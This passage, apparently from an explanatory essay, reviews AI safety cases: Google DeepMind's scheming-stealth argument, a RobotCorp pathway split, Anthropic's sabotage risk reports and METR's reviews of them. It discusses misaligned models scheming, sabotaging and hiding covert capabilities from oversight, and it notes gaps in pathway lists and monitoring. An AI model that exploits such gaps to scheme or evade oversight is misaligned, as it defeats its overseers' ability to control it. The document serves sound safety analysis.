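Google DeepMind could narrow its top claim to harm through scheming, which would exclude accidents. Scheming is covert by definition, so it requires some stealth, but the company would still have to explain why it requires as much stealth as a top human has. To do that, it would need evidence about how well its own oversight works. The reviewers found no such evidence in the paper and described the comparison with employees as an intuitive analogy.

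The company does not appear to have published a reply. The reviewers understood from its researchers that the top claim was deliberately broad, because the researchers assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned. This explanation does not address the CrowdStrike example, which casts doubt on that assumption. However, the original paper anticipated several of the other objections, including that oversight of AI systems may be weaker than oversight of people.

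### Adding a split over pathways

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether another company could build on the Google DeepMind case. Its example is an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. RobotCorp's top claim is that using the agent for three months has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, which includes any death and any loss above $10 million.

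The researchers first split this claim by cause and gave each cause a share of the permitted risk:

> 1/20,000 for human malice + 1/40,000 for mistakes + 1/40,000 for scheming = 1/10,000.

This avoids the problem of risks that are acceptable separately but not together. The side-claim is that every harmful scenario belongs to exactly one branch, and a scenario with several causes goes to the branch for its dominant cause. As in other splits over a list, overlap would do no harm. But a scenario with mixed causes could be left out of every branch, because the people working on each branch leave it to the others. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tried their rule on such scenarios.

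They then split the scheming branch by pathway. The agent could harm people through the robot software it writes, or it could act directly on RobotCorp's own systems. For the first pathway, they offer three lines of support: Google DeepMind's inability argument, checks on the agent's code before it enters the product, and physical limits on the robots that no software can change.

The physical limits are an important improvement. If the hardware cannot move a robot arm fast enough to injure anyone, a worker standing next to it is safe whether the bad code came from scheming or from a mistake, just as the small reservoir protected the patient from every cause of an overdose. RobotCorp's argument for this pathway therefore doesn't need the premise that harm requires stealth. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the split over pathways, with its added controls, fixes the limitation of the inability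 argument, and they expect to drop that argument from any later version.

Nobody has so far collected evidence that the new controls work, and the branches for malice and mistakes refer to separate safety cases that the project did not write. The draft also gives the software pathway the full 1 in 40,000 allowed for scheming, which leaves nothing for the other pathway, although the researchers say they have not yet divided the allowance. When they compared their case with British guidance on disloyal employees, they found that the pathways left out some risks, such as the agent's possible influence on staff. They ended up changing the purpose of the case, so that RobotCorp would use it to decide whether to pay for more work on the controls before deciding whether to deploy the agent.

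### How Anthropic justifies its list of pathways

Anthropic has published a series of risk reports that also work through pathways. The first, the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, covered the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would take misaligned actions leading to a later catastrophe. According to Bowman, the analysis took six months, needed information from hundreds of people and identified nine "representative" pathways. Anthropic chose them largely by asking where the model was likely to have the most power, such as inside Anthropic or a major government. In its summary of the report, Anthropic says it also had general reasons to think the risk was low, but did not find them sufficient without separately analyzing the "most salient" pathways.

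A representative list of pathways, unlike a complete one, can support a claim about all pathways only if the unlisted ones are similar enough for the same safeguards to work against them, and that needs a separate argument. Later reports cover the unlisted pathways more fully. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report analyses eight pathways and then adds a section called "Other pathways".

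The August 2026 report makes the whole split explicit. It covers the model Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one that Anthropic had not released, and divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into three parts:

> total = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that somebody created deliberately.

The first two parts concern misalignment that nobody intended. The three parts cover every case because the last is "everything else", and that open-ended part is the difficult one. Anthropic rates it low essentially because its staff thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, and these eight pathways cover the possibilities they found. This is the same kind of support that a diligent hazard search provides.

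Another weakness of the first part is a shared cause of error. Anthropic divides this part by kind of misalignment, and several of the subclaims rest on not having observed the dangerous kinds. This is evidence only if Anthropic would probably have noticed them, so the report first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If that claim is false, several others lose their support.

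The right list also depends on who can use a model. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 says that making Fable 5 generally available created new pathways to harm. A list that was complete for a model used only inside the company may be incomplete once the model is released publicly, even if the model has not changed.

### What outside reviewers made of the reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports and had far more access than the team that studied the Google DeepMind case. For the pilot report, it saw unredacted drafts and other internal material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) endorsed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, while doubting some of the arguments and evidence.

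METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which combines general claims with an analysis of each pathway. It found that the report presented its evidence clearly on the whole and suggested more analysis in places. The review did not cover other harmful effects of the model, so it gives no assurance that the categories in Anthropic's wider risk assessment are complete.

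METR was more critical of another branch, the February report's argument that the risk of catastrophe from AI models automating research and development was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. If METR is right, an overall claim of low risk that depends on every category also lacks adequate support, however good the work on sabotage is.

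Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an external review of the August report, but had not done so when the newsletter article *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discussed the report. By then, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", which makes an outside check on the list of pathways more valuable.

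### One safety case or several

Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection to much of this work. Many safety cases for AI models begin when the model is finished, and the argument that it is safe to release is based on tests that have not revealed dangerous behaviour. They reply that in aviation, an engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. They want a safety case to start before training and continue until the developer retires the model. It would include, for example, a decision to change the training data so that the model learns less about making biological weapons.

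They also criticise a proposal by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues to write separate cases for stages such as pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They argue that the stages affect each other, so the system should be evaluated as a whole.

Others split the safety case for practical reasons. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that nobody could yet write a complete safety case for an advanced model, and offered their template as a building block for one. Barrett and colleagues emphasise customers like RobotCorp, which buys the model as a component and has to argue for the safety of its own product. RobotCorp could not rely on the Google DeepMind case, because that case depends on oversight that exists inside Google and does not come with the model, its threshold for harm is about a hundred times higher than RobotCorp's, and some of its defeaters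 remain unresolved. Suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways state the conditions under which their claims hold, and Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same.

The York objection seems right about separate cases written without reference to each other, but contracts between the cases could answer much of it. Suppose the pretraining case guarantees that the developer removed detailed texts on dangerous viruses from the data. The deployment case can rely on this guarantee only by assuming that nobody puts the information back, and later training on laboratory manuals would violate that assumption. If the deployment case states the assumption, the team that adds the manuals can see that it has to reopen the argument.

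Even with contracts, the objection to starting late still applies. Once a model is finished, its developer can test it, restrict it or keep it from the public, but would have to train it again to remove something from the pretraining data.
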